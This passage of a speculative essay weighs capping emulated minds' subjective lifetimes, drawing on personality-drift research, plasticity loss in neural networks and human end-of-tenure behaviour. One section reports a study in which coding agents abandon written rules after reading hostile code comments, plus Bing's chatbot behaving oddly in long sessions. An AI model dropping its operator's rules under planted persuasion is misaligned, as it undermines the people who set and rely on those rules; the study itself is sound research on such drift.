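Capping subjective lifetimes to prevent rigidity replaces old minds with young ones, which increases drift per subjective year if people change fastest in youth. By the noise-adjusted figures from Roberts and DelVecchio's data, a college-age mind would typically move 0.81 standard deviations away from the common trend in 6.7 years. If individual shifts kept accumulating at random, a mind that started at fifty would take about 29 years to move as far, or 12 years without the noise adjustment.

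A rule that allowed every copy ten subjective years would therefore permit much more drift in some copies than in others. An operator might want a guard to come from a template scanned at fifty and to run only for short periods, but might accept more drift in a researcher to get a mind that learns easily. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers and later ones to be young people who learn better. If he is right, drift within each run could increase as the emulation economy matures.

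Scanning new young people, unlike resetting existing minds, brings in the values of a new generation. A society that kept scanning new people might therefore change its outlook quickly, even if no individual mind ran for long.

The case for using older minds is much weaker if Bleidorn and her co-authors are right that rank-order stability hardly increases after 25. Replacing a sixty-year-old mind with a thirty-year-old one would add little unpredictable drift. It would still add some mean-level change, because people change most between 20 and 40, but that change is towards greater conscientiousness and emotional stability, which a security officer would probably welcome. Youth would mainly be a problem for operators who used minds scanned in their teens or early twenties. The engineer scanned at forty would already be past the years of fastest change.

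### Small changes over centuries

Old minds may pose a different danger, since slow changes in one direction can add up. Wright and colleagues estimate that openness falls by an average of 0.0072 standard deviations per year. Over three centuries at that rate, it would fall by 2.2 standard deviations, leaving the average mind less open than about 98 percent of people were at the start. Roberts and his co-authors also found greater change in longer studies, as one would expect if small shifts accumulate.

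Whether this trend would matter more than individual departures from it depends on how settled people are. Over 6.7 years in late middle age, openness falls by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations, while a typical individual shifts by 0.39. If individual shifts kept accumulating at random, the common trend would take roughly 430 years to exceed them. If people tended to return to a baseline, so that their shifts stopped growing at 0.39, it would take about 54 years. A long-running mind with a settled disposition would therefore be more predictable, but it could still change from how it began.

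These calculations extend a human trend far beyond any human lifespan, and its causes may not last that long. Milfont and colleagues suggest that values change slowly with biological and psychological maturation. A mind probably does not keep maturing for three centuries, and an emulation need not undergo the biological part. Some changes may come from raising children, retiring, or knowing that little time is left, experiences that a copy might have once, many times or never.

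Some of this drift, such as a decline in selfishness, might be welcome. But minds that grew steadily more attached to tradition could eventually become an old and powerful group unwilling to accept changes that everyone else wanted. The surveys cannot show which of these effects would be larger after a century, even for humans.

### Minds among their own copies

Most people in these surveys lived among family, friends and colleagues of different ages who could notice when they changed. They usually had the same body from one survey to the next, and the world around them moved at the speed they were used to. Some of their stability may have come from these conditions. Gvirtz and colleagues cite studies of how migration, university, parenthood, financial crisis and war affect people's values. A fast emulation could face upheavals that none of those studies covers, such as losing nearly all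 contact with people who run at human speed.

An emulated mind might also spend most of its time among copies. Hanson expects many teams to be created together, socialise mainly among themselves and develop distinct cultures soon after copying. Copies of the same person could help one another stay the same, because they remember the same earlier life. They could just as easily reinforce one another's new opinions until the whole team's views had shifted in the same direction. A questionnaire study of unrelated people with different friends does not estimate either effect.

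The usual measures would need adapting, because rank-order stability depends on differences between people, and copies made from one saved state all start with the same score. The later spread of their scores would measure how far chance and experience had separated them, and the change in their average would measure how far they had drifted together. An operator could also compare copies that live among a mix of other minds with copies that live only among themselves. Twenty subjective years of such a study would take four calendar years at five times human speed, or about a week at 1,000 times.

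## Artificial learners that run long without biological aging

A learning program can train for a long time without the bodily aging that confounds human studies. If it learns worse after long training than it did at the start, something about the training must be the cause. Researchers can also copy the program at any point and test the copy, much as an operator could with an emulation.

Most of these programs are artificial neural networks, layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections called weights. During training, a method called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to an error, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Brains have no known mechanism that does exactly this. They also sleep, grow and prune synapses, and use chemical messengers to control how readily synapses change. Because an emulation would copy the brain's rules, artificial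 learners are evidence that experience alone can make a learner rigid, but they can't be used to determine how many subjective years this would take in an emulation.

### A fuller memory takes longer to search

Long experience might slow a mind down without damaging it. Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* that older adults do worse on many mental tests because they have more memories to search, and that the scores are not evidence of failing brains. Brink (2014) reports in *An Aging Brain Is Still Pretty Smart* that Ramscar, a linguistics researcher at the University of Tübingen, fed far more information into a computer model of an older adult than into a model of a young one. The older model did not deteriorate, but it had more places to look for each answer, so it was slower and slightly forgetful. Ramscar would expect the same of anyone who knows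 more.

The simulations reproduced how scores on several tests change across adulthood and how they vary more among older people. They also correctly predicted that older adults would be more sensitive to small differences between test items. One of the tests asks people to memorise pairs of words and recall the second word when they hear the first. In one set of results, the average score fell from 78 percent for people in their twenties to 70 percent for people in their thirties, which is early for brain deterioration to be the cause. Ramscar argues that people who have used English for longer have learned more thoroughly which words do not go together, so they find unrelated pairs harder to memorise.

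The theory also fits a puzzle about vocabulary that a linguist raises in Language Log's *Too much information*. People without dementia get better at defining words until about the age of 80, but from their mid-thirties they get worse at finding the word for a picture. Someone who knows more words can define more of them, but has more words to search through when naming something.

How much this would slow an emulation depends on how minds search their memories. Suppose someone has a million memories at thirty and ten million at three hundred. If a search checked every memory in turn, it would take ten times as long. If each step ruled out half of the remaining candidates, the search would take about 23 steps instead of 20.

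Two specialists in aging objected to the paper soon after it appeared. Denise Park of the University of Texas at Dallas told Brink that even healthy brains shrink with age in areas concerned with learning, reasoning and memory. She accepts that knowledge may slow people down, but thinks that wear does too. The British psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, quoted in The Neurocritic's *Hot Topic* (2014), complained that the model leaves out forgetting. If old memories fade, or new ones displace them, the store of memories stops growing and the slowing stops. An emulation that forgot as people do would reach a stable speed without any cap.

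The timing of the slowdown is also a problem for Ramscar's explanation. Psychologists Zach Hambrick and Timothy Salthouse found that knowledge, measured for example by crosswords, climbs steeply between the ages of 20 and 50 and then levels off, according to WBUR (2014). But response times in the German number-task experiment described earlier were still rising among people in their eighties and nineties. Knowledge that stopped growing at 50 could not explain that rise, although crosswords measure only part of what a person has learned. A commenter on Language Log adds that performance also declines on tests that hardly involve words, such as mental rotation, and that the paper does not address them.

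*Age-Related Increases in Verbal Knowledge Are Not Associated With Word Finding Problems* tested the theory more directly by measuring how often a large group of healthy adults had a name on the tip of their tongue but could not produce it. These failures became more common with age, but people with more verbal knowledge had fewer of them, even after the researchers controlled for education and reasoning ability. This makes it hard to blame word-finding trouble on knowledge alone. However, an earlier study found the opposite, and comparing different people cannot show what would happen to one person who kept learning for centuries.

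Even if Ramscar is right, slower retrieval is a poor reason to end a copy, because its operator could compensate by raising the speed factor and paying more rent. Extra speed would not help with the word pairs, where old knowledge interferes with learning something new, a problem closer to rigidity.

### Networks that stop learning

Artificial neural networks can lose much of their ability to learn, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Their main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to build a long sequence of equally difficult tasks. Each task required a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 pictures 250 times, and the researchers then measured its accuracy on 200 new pictures before giving it another pair of objects.

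Accuracy often rose over the first few tasks and then fell. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a drop from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Since guessing would score 50 percent, the network had lost nearly a third of its advantage over chance. By then it did about as well as a simpler network with no intermediate layers that started afresh on every task. Forgetting cannot explain the drop, because each test covered only the objects the network had just been trained on.

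A different experiment resembles an employer's choice between keeping an old worker and training a new one. The researchers taught a network to recognise five classes of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network did better at first, but it lost its lead after about 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower than the new network's.

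A learner can fail even when its surroundings stay the same and so, in Hanson's terms, no change in the job has made it obsolete. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") to walk across a floor whose friction never changed. It improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt.

Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to any input. Others had become too similar to one another to add much. The weights in the standard networks had also kept growing, and large weights tend to reduce the effect of each new correction.

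### Larger networks and gentler changes

Those networks were small and their tasks artificial, so it was unclear whether modern language models would have the same problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (adjustable weights), not counting the table that stores the vocabulary. They trained each model on five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then started again with fresh text, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

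Practice with other languages made Vietnamese easier for the larger models at first, but every model eventually began to learn it less efficiently. The decline started later in larger models, roughly according to the formula

tasks before decline = 0.000013 × parameters^0.8269

where a task is five billion tokens of one language. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by only about 77 percent. The table applies the formula to four sizes, the last two of which are larger than any model in the experiment.

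| Parameters | Tokens before decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

The extrapolations agree with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite. In that study, models with one billion parameters became harder to adapt to new tasks after training on more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with seven billion showed no consistent loss by that point. But the formula is not a guide to brains, because synapses differ from parameters and people learn from much more than words. Applied to 170 trillion synapses, it would put the start of decline at about 38 quadrillion tokens, which someone who heard 20,000 words a day would need roughly five billion years to reach.

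The losses were also small. In most models, learning efficiency changed so little that differences between the languages could hide the change. The researchers found no single cause. The number of dormant units grew in two of the three models they examined most closely, but not in the smallest, which had lost the most plasticity.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspect that earlier experiments exaggerated how much networks lose their ability to learn, because those experiments switched tasks abruptly. They blended each task into the next, for example by averaging the old and new versions of a picture or by replacing the training examples a few at a time. With these gradual changes, networks stayed able to learn for much longer across four test settings. Liu and Mou compare training to descending into a valley, where lower ground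 means fewer errors. An abrupt change of task reshapes the terrain and may leave the network stuck in a hollow that is a poor solution to the new task. When the task changes gradually, the valley moves a little at a time and the network can follow it.

Gradual change probably delays the loss without preventing it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of their smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, with no switches, and these declined too. The largest of the three fell below its starting performance after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

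If brains resembled networks in this respect, an emulation's speed would affect how rigid its mind became. A worker running at 1,000 times human speed in Hanson's economy would have 83 subjective years to adjust to each doubling of the economy, while a slow retiree would have less than an hour. Slow retirement would therefore expose a mind to the kind of abrupt change that harms networks most, but the retiree might experience too little subjective time for the harm to accumulate.

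### Renewing a mind a little at a time

A cheap remedy exists for the loss of plasticity in networks. Dohare and colleagues call it continual backpropagation. The program trains the network as usual, but it also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

utility = 0.99 × previous utility + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer hardly uses its output. The program periodically gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb what the network has already learned. It then protects the unit from replacement for a while to give it time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 classes, the program replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of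 plasticity.

Simpler methods also helped in many cases. A penalty on large weights kept networks learning over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. Several popular training techniques worsened the loss of learning ability, so much of the rigidity came from how engineers trained the networks rather than being inevitable after long experience.

Ending a copy because it has become rigid may therefore be excessive. Deletion and reset discard the whole run to remove a fault that might lie in a small part of the mind. Renewing only that part would let the same person continue. A good emulation might do some of this renewal on its own, through the brain's normal growth and pruning of synapses.

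However, nobody has a utility score for the parts of a brain, and a part that a person seldom uses may still matter a lot. The engineer scanned at forty might face a serious bribe only once in fifty years. Whatever leads her to refuse it would be inactive the rest of the time, so it could be replaced if the score were based on activity. The network experiments would not reveal this danger, because they measured success by accuracy on the current tasks. Renewal might then cure rigidity but cause value drift, and a guard would need new loyalty tests after every few rounds.

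### Coding agents that stop following their rules

Language models also provide some evidence about drift, although their weights are normally frozen once they are in use. During a long session, the context changes instead. The context is the text so far, which the model processes again at every step. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software with little supervision, to see whether a growing context makes them break their rules.

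Each agent received a written rule that put one value ahead of another, and then 12 programming requests in random order. One rule required the agent to pass on raw user records because they were more useful for analysis, while the opposite rule required it to anonymize them. The other rules ranked security against convenience or efficiency. In half of the conditions, the researchers added code comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about legal penalties. They ran each condition ten times with each of three models, GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and used a program to search the resulting code for violations.

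The results varied greatly between models. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from no deliberate violations at the start to violations in every run by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 had no deliberate violations, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule throughout one run but never in the other nine. But Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini both drifted substantially when the comments argued for privacy, and when they argued for security over convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 moved in the opposite direction on privacy, giving up a rule that protected it.

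With only ten runs per condition, finding no violations is weak evidence that a model follows the rule reliably. A model that broke the rule in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing ten without a violation. The study was also short compared with an emulation's career, and the researchers had to make the rules somewhat contrived so that every choice was clear-cut.

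Time alone had much less effect than hostile comments. Without those comments, Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the convenience rule more often as the session went on, but a second language model checking for deliberate violations found none there, so these may have been mistakes. Under pressure, violations usually became more frequent with each request, but by then the agents had read more hostile comments as well as worked longer.

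GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which their training had probably taught them to value. The agents gave up an instruction that conflicted with what they already favoured, which is hardly value drift in the sense of coming to care about different things. Arike and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2025. Saebo and colleagues report that their agents were more likely to abandon a goal the more it conflicted with the model's values. An operator who wanted obedient copies might therefore gain more from choosing minds that agreed with their instructions than from shortening their runs.

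Starting a new session would clear the context, as a reset clears a copy's memories, but the comments would remain in the code and could persuade the next agent in the same way.

### Microsoft's limit on Bing chats

Microsoft applied a cap of this kind in February 2023, while testing a new chatbot in its Bing search engine with a limited group of users. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes the odd and sometimes disturbing behaviour that people had reported. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply, and explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

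Search Engine Journal reports that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, well above the cap. When a session reached the limit, the user had to start a new topic and the program cleared the context. The cap worked as a reset to a saved state, the model's frozen weights. Microsoft expected few people to mind, since by its figures the vast majority found their answer within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

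Microsoft announced the cap on a Friday and relaxed it the following Tuesday to six turns per session and 60 per day (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). In a follow-up post, Microsoft wrote that many users had asked for a return to longer chats. By the end of March, the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 per day (Tech Newsday, 2023, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*). Sessions could then run past the 15 questions at which problems had appeared, although Microsoft may have improved the chatbot in the meantime.

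Microsoft also acknowledged in the follow-up post that internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions. This supports the rule suggested earlier for loyalty-tested copies, which is to keep runs within lengths that testers have observed. Microsoft followed such a rule for a few days, then gave in to customers who wanted a better search tool. An employer whose best emulated engineer was about to reach her limit would have much more to lose by enforcing it.

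## What fixed end dates and turnover do among humans

Bing's chatbot could not prepare for the end of a session, but an emulated person would know when her run was due to end and might have decades to prepare. A horizon effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one's time or tenure will end. Humans face many known end dates, including last terms in office, retirement ages and the final rounds of laboratory games. Their behaviour near those dates is the closest available evidence of how a cap would affect emulated minds.

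### A return that comes too late

A payoff that arrives after someone's end date counts for them only if they care about what follows. Suppose a project costs 1 unit now and returns 3 units in ten years. A mind with fifteen years left would collect the return itself and come out 2 units ahead. A mind with five years left would pay the cost, and a successor would collect the return. For that mind, the project is worth

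value = 3 × concern for the successor − 1

where a concern of 1 means caring about the successor as much as about oneself. The project breaks even at a concern of one third. Anyone who cares less than that will turn it down, although the mind and its successor together would gain 2 units.

People usually also value later returns less than immediate ones. The table shows the effect of discounting the return by 5 percent a year.

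| Concern for the successor | Value without discounting | Value with 5 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/4 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| 1/2 | +0.5 | −0.08 |
| 1 | +2 | +0.84 |

Discounting raises the level of concern for its successor at which a mind breaks even on the project from 33 to 54 percent. A mind that cares only about itself refuses the project in every case, and one that cares fully about its successor accepts it at any discount rate up to about 11.6 percent.

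An emulation's speed also affects which projects it can live to see finished. A bridge that takes five calendar years to build takes 25 subjective years for a mind running at five times human speed and 5,000 for one running at 1,000 times. Under a cap of fifty subjective years, the slower mind could see the bridge open, while the faster one would reach its limit less than three weeks after the project began. Under almost any cap, a fast mind working on projects in the physical world would have to leave them for its successors to finish.

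### Imagining more or less time

Psychologists study how the time people expect to have left affects their choices by asking volunteers to imagine a different future. In a typical experiment, people choose whom to spend some free time with, such as a close relative or the author of a book they have just read. Older people tend to choose someone they are close to. Fung, Carstensen and Lutz reported in 1999 that when older people imagined their doctor calling about a medical advance that would let them live far longer than expected, their choices resembled those of younger people. Younger people who imagined that they would soon move chose close companions, as older people do.

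The usual explanation is that people with a long future seek knowledge and new contacts that may be useful later, while people with a short one prefer what is emotionally meaningful now. If so, part of what looks like psychological aging is a response to having little time left. This might partly explain older adults' weaker appetite for mental challenges, described earlier in the aging research. An emulation without a lifetime cap might keep that appetite for much longer.

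A cap could therefore produce the behaviour it was meant to prevent. A copy with five subjective years left might stop meeting new colleagues and learning new tools, even though it was still able to do both. Its supervisor would see an old worker who had lost interest in anything new, and might conclude that the limit was set correctly. The supervisor could test this by extending the copy's run without warning. If its curiosity returned, the end date had caused the loss of interest.

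In later experiments, the effect disappeared when people were mentally tired. Researchers varied mental fatigue and how much time participants imagined having, first in 101 younger adults and then in 42 younger and 39 older ones. Among people who were not tired, imagining a short horizon increased the preference for close companions over knowledgeable ones in both age groups. Tired younger adults preferred close companions whatever horizon they imagined.

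In all these experiments, people briefly imagine a situation and then make a hypothetical choice about whom to spend time with. The results are good evidence that social preferences can change quickly when the expected future changes, but poor evidence about honesty or loyalty. They also cannot show how someone would feel after living with a fixed end date for forty years, since people may get used to it.

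### Cooperation before the last round

The end of a relationship removes a reason to treat the other person well. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each player earns 51 points if both cooperate and 39 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 63 and the cooperator 22. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and earn less than if both had cooperated.

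When the same two players meet repeatedly, each risks losing the other's future cooperation by defecting, but a known last round undermines this deterrent. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players should defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

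Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) tested how far people follow this reasoning in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one in which students played 20 or 30 games, each with a newly drawn partner. Each game lasted four or eight rounds. Some students had the payoffs above, and others had a harder version in which a lone defector earned 87 points and the cooperator only 5.

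How sure must a player be that the partner will cooperate before it is worth the risk? The researchers compare two simple strategies, always defecting and cooperating until someone defects. The required confidence is

confidence = loss ÷ (rounds − 1 + loss − gain)

The loss is what a player gives up by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and the gain is the extra a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. Both are multiples of the 12 points each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. In the easier version the loss is 17/12 and the gain is 1, so a player needs to be only 19 percent sure over eight rounds. The table compares this threshold with what students did in games 16 to 30.

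| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Harder, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easier, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easier, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version, but cooperation at the start depended heavily on the game's length and payoffs. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games with the same 41 percent threshold, although one was twice as long as the other. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have more to gain, rather than because they have difficulty reasoning back through eight rounds.

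Cooperation also broke down earlier as players gained experience. In the easier eight-round game, it fell sharply after six rounds in the early games and after four or five in the later ones. Most players learned to cooperate up to a chosen round and then defect, each trying to do so slightly before their partner. The process was slow. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with a model fitted to each player, early-round cooperation still survived in the easier eight-round game but soon fell below 10 percent in the other three versions.

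An emulation that had lived through many endings might therefore behave worse near the next one. A reset would erase that experience, so each copy would approach its last weeks as a beginner unless it had learned from its predecessors' notes when to stop cooperating.

Hiding the end date might help people cooperate. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* describes a 2005 experiment by Dal Bó in which people cooperated more in open-ended games than in fixed-length games with the same expected number of rounds. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible between rational players.

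An operator could apply this by giving each copy a 2 percent chance of being ended in each subjective year. The average run would last fifty years, and no copy would know which year was its last. But about 13 percent of copies would run for more than a century and 5 percent for more than 150 years, which defeats the purpose of a cap on drift. If the operator also set a maximum of a hundred years, copies that reached the hundredth year would know it was their last, but only about one in seven would get that far.

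### Governors who cannot run again

Term limits are a useful test because they take away a politician's next election but not the rest of the politician's life. A governor in a final term may expect to live in the state for another thirty years. Any decline in performance therefore comes mainly from lost accountability, because voters can no longer reward or punish the governor. It is weak evidence of how people behave when their lives are about to end.

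Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared US governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Under Democratic governors, taxes and spending changed when a term limit ruled out re-election. According to Besley and Case, the resulting cycle in state finances lowered incomes in the years when the limit applied. When they repeated the analysis in 2003 with data up to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually faded, and they could not explain why.

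Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, found a likely explanation in the length of the limits. Between 1965 and 1992, fourteen states changed from allowing governors one term to allowing two, which made two comparisons possible. The first is between first-term governors who could run again and those who could not. Both groups had won the office once, so a difference between them reflects accountability. The second is between first-term and second-term governors who could not run again. Neither group had an election ahead, but the second-term governors had more experience and had been reelected. The researchers call the difference between these two groups competence.

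The table gives both differences, measured against first-term governors who could not run again.

| Outcome | First term, could run again | Second term, could not run again |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | about 5% lower | about 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | about 4% lower | about 3% lower |
| State borrowing cost | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Yearly economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher (uncertain) |

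Accountability and competence mattered about equally. As more states allowed a second term, more of the governors who could not run again had already won re-election, and their competence offset their weaker incentives. That would make term limits seem to lose their effect, as Besley and Case had observed.

The size of these effects depends on some debatable choices. Alt and colleagues treat low taxes and spending as signs of good performance because voters tend to punish governors who raise them, but someone who wanted better public services might disagree. Many of the fourteen states are in the South, although the results there were mostly similar to those elsewhere. When they compared states with two-term limits to states with none, they found higher taxes and borrowing costs under governors who could not run again, but no clear difference in spending or growth. List and Sturm also found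 strong effects of electoral incentives on governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000.

### Stealing in a last term

Brazilian data show a more serious kind of misconduct among mayors, who may serve no more than two terms in a row. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) measured corruption using government audits of how local governments spent federal money. They found that mayors who could seek re-election misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than those who could not.

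IDP's *Brazilian electoral system*, a summary by a Brazilian teaching and research institute, gives the sample as 476 observations and classifies the research as a randomised trial. That label is wrong because voters decided which mayors reached a second term. Second-term mayors had had four more years to learn how to steal without attracting attention, but they had also survived an election that should have removed some of the worst. These biases work in opposite directions, so the 27 percent could be too high or too low.

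Ferraz and Finan report that the gap was larger where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This is consistent with elections doing the most good where other checks are weak. It also suggests that better auditing and a credible threat of prosecution could replace some of the discipline that a last term removes. But prosecuting an emulation after it had been deleted would punish nobody, or would punish a successor who had not committed the crime.

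Losing an incentive can also make people more honest about what they want. Alt and colleagues cite studies of members of Congress in their final terms. Some found that members voted less often, with no clear change in how they voted, while others found that they voted more sincerely. In Smart and Sturm's model, from *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, a limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their preferences to keep it. Voters can then identify and remove those whose preferences differ from theirs, and a two-term limit can leave voters better off.

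Removing people on a schedule has an obvious cost, since some of them are good at the job. The political scientist Anthony Fowler makes this point in a primer for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, which notes that term limits would force out high-quality officials along with the incompetent and corrupt. (All this evidence comes from places where officials obeyed the limit, which some national leaders do not.)

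### Chief executives and research spending

Chief executives near retirement seem to show the investment problem most clearly. Firms usually deduct research spending from the current year's profits, but the resulting products may not earn anything until the chief executive has left. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profits can therefore raise that bonus by cutting research. In 1991, Dechow and Sloan reported that research spending fell before chief executives departed.

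Later work has made this hard to interpret. Murphy and Zimmerman argued in 1993 that poor performance explained the cuts, since a struggling firm may both cut research spending and replace its chief executive. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected executives to invest less in their last years but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest then. Butler and Newman found no cuts in 1989 when they compared firms whose chief executives were about to leave with similar firms, and Cazier reached the same conclusion in 2011.

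*R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* accepts that research spending often falls before executives retire but questions whether selfishness explains it, because research budgets are public and boards can see any cuts. It cites a 2004 study by Cheng, which found that compensation committees adjusted executives' contracts near retirement to discourage such cuts. If so, executives may keep investing because their boards watch them and pay them to. The mixed results would then show that overseers can manage a horizon effect, at least when they can observe the investment.

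The executive can also spend a bonus after leaving the job. A bonus for a careful handover gives little incentive to a copy whose run is about to end, unless the copy can enjoy it in retirement or wants a successor to have it. Oversight alone would therefore solve less of the problem for emulations than it may for companies.

### Scientific fields after a star dies

Turnover can help people who never held the post. The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. Of the 12,935 eminent researchers in the study, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Half of those who died were 61 or younger.

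The researchers identified the small subfields in which each scientist had recently worked by using an algorithm that groups articles by content. They matched these with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died. They then compared the changes in the two sets, which removes any trend that affected both, such as a general rise in publishing.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published fewer articles in the subfield and other scientists published more. In a 2015 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the average rise among non-collaborators at 8.6 percent. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield and drew on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in that version that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long".

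The stars could have discouraged competitors without having become rigid with age. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist at all, and most of the newcomers arrived after especially accomplished stars died. The researchers also note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept radically new theories more slowly than novices do.

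A star's death did not always open the field to outsiders. Fewer entered where the star's collaborators controlled funding or publication, and some evidence suggests that close-knit groups also kept them out. A known end date might make this worse, because a star who expected to leave in ten years could place loyal successors in advance. In the sample, 41 percent of the scientists died suddenly and had no such opportunity. The researchers also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

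### When professors no longer had to retire

A cap on how long people can hold a job matters only if they would otherwise stay, and many professors stayed once their cap was lifted. The United States abolished mandatory retirement for most workers in 1986, but colleges and universities could still make professors retire at 70 until 1994. *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement Flows?* (Ashenfelter and Card, 2002) compared retirement before and after this exemption ended. Under the old rule, about 90 percent of professors still teaching at 70 retired within two years, but fewer than half did after the rule ended.

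Ashenfelter and Card report in the published version that after the age limit was removed, professors' retirement rates at 70 and 71 fell by two thirds, to about the level for 69-year-olds. The limit had therefore pushed out many people who wanted to continue. Rates below 70 did not change, so removing the limit did not persuade younger professors to delay retirement. The sample covers institutions with pension plans in which each professor builds up an individual account, and professors with other kinds of pension might behave differently.

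These results count against relying on old minds to leave secure posts voluntarily. A tenured professor, like an emulation that runs a government, has little to fear from younger rivals. Retirement rates don't show whether universities were better off when professors left at 70. The evidence on star researchers who died suggests that some newcomers might have benefited, but most professors are not stars, and a retired professor can go on publishing.

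### When the same person starts again

Emulations differ from all these people because an emulation's successor after a reset is the same person as she was at the start of the run, whereas a governor's successor may be a rival. This could weaken horizon effects considerably. The engineer scanned at forty might care about her successor almost as much as about herself, in which case she would take on the ten-year project with five years left. Or she might feel that the successor's life is no substitute for her own. People often care about their children and want to leave a legacy, but no human has had a successor who shares forty years of their memories, so we cannot tell from human data which response would be more common. An operator could favour minds that care about their successors, just as it could favour minds that accept ending.

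Concern for successors would also restore some accountability. Employers could treat a lineage as having a single reputation, so that if a copy cheated a customer in its last week, later copies would lose contracts. As with the project, a theft that gains the copy 1 unit and loses its successors 3 is attractive only if the copy gives their interests less than one third of the weight it gives its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy's last round would no longer be the lineage's last, and the next partner would know how the lineage had behaved. This fails if nobody discovers the theft, or if the copy has come to resent the successors who get to start again.

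Slow retirement preserves more of the ordinary incentives to work well. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed could see a bridge open five calendar years later after less than two subjective days, and the operator could make a comfortable retirement depend on good work. These incentives would probably help, but the evidence on governors is a reason not to expect too much. Governors who could not run again performed worse, even though they too kept their lives, savings and reputations after leaving office.

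The benefits of turnover also depend on the kind of ending. If outsiders hesitate to challenge an eminent scientist, resetting her to a younger state gives them little encouragement, because she is still eminent and back at work the next day. Retiring her or moving her to another role would open the field more, provided that her other copies did not keep outsiders out, as the stars' collaborators sometimes did. A limit on time in a role would therefore serve this purpose better than a reset, and it would not require ending anyone.

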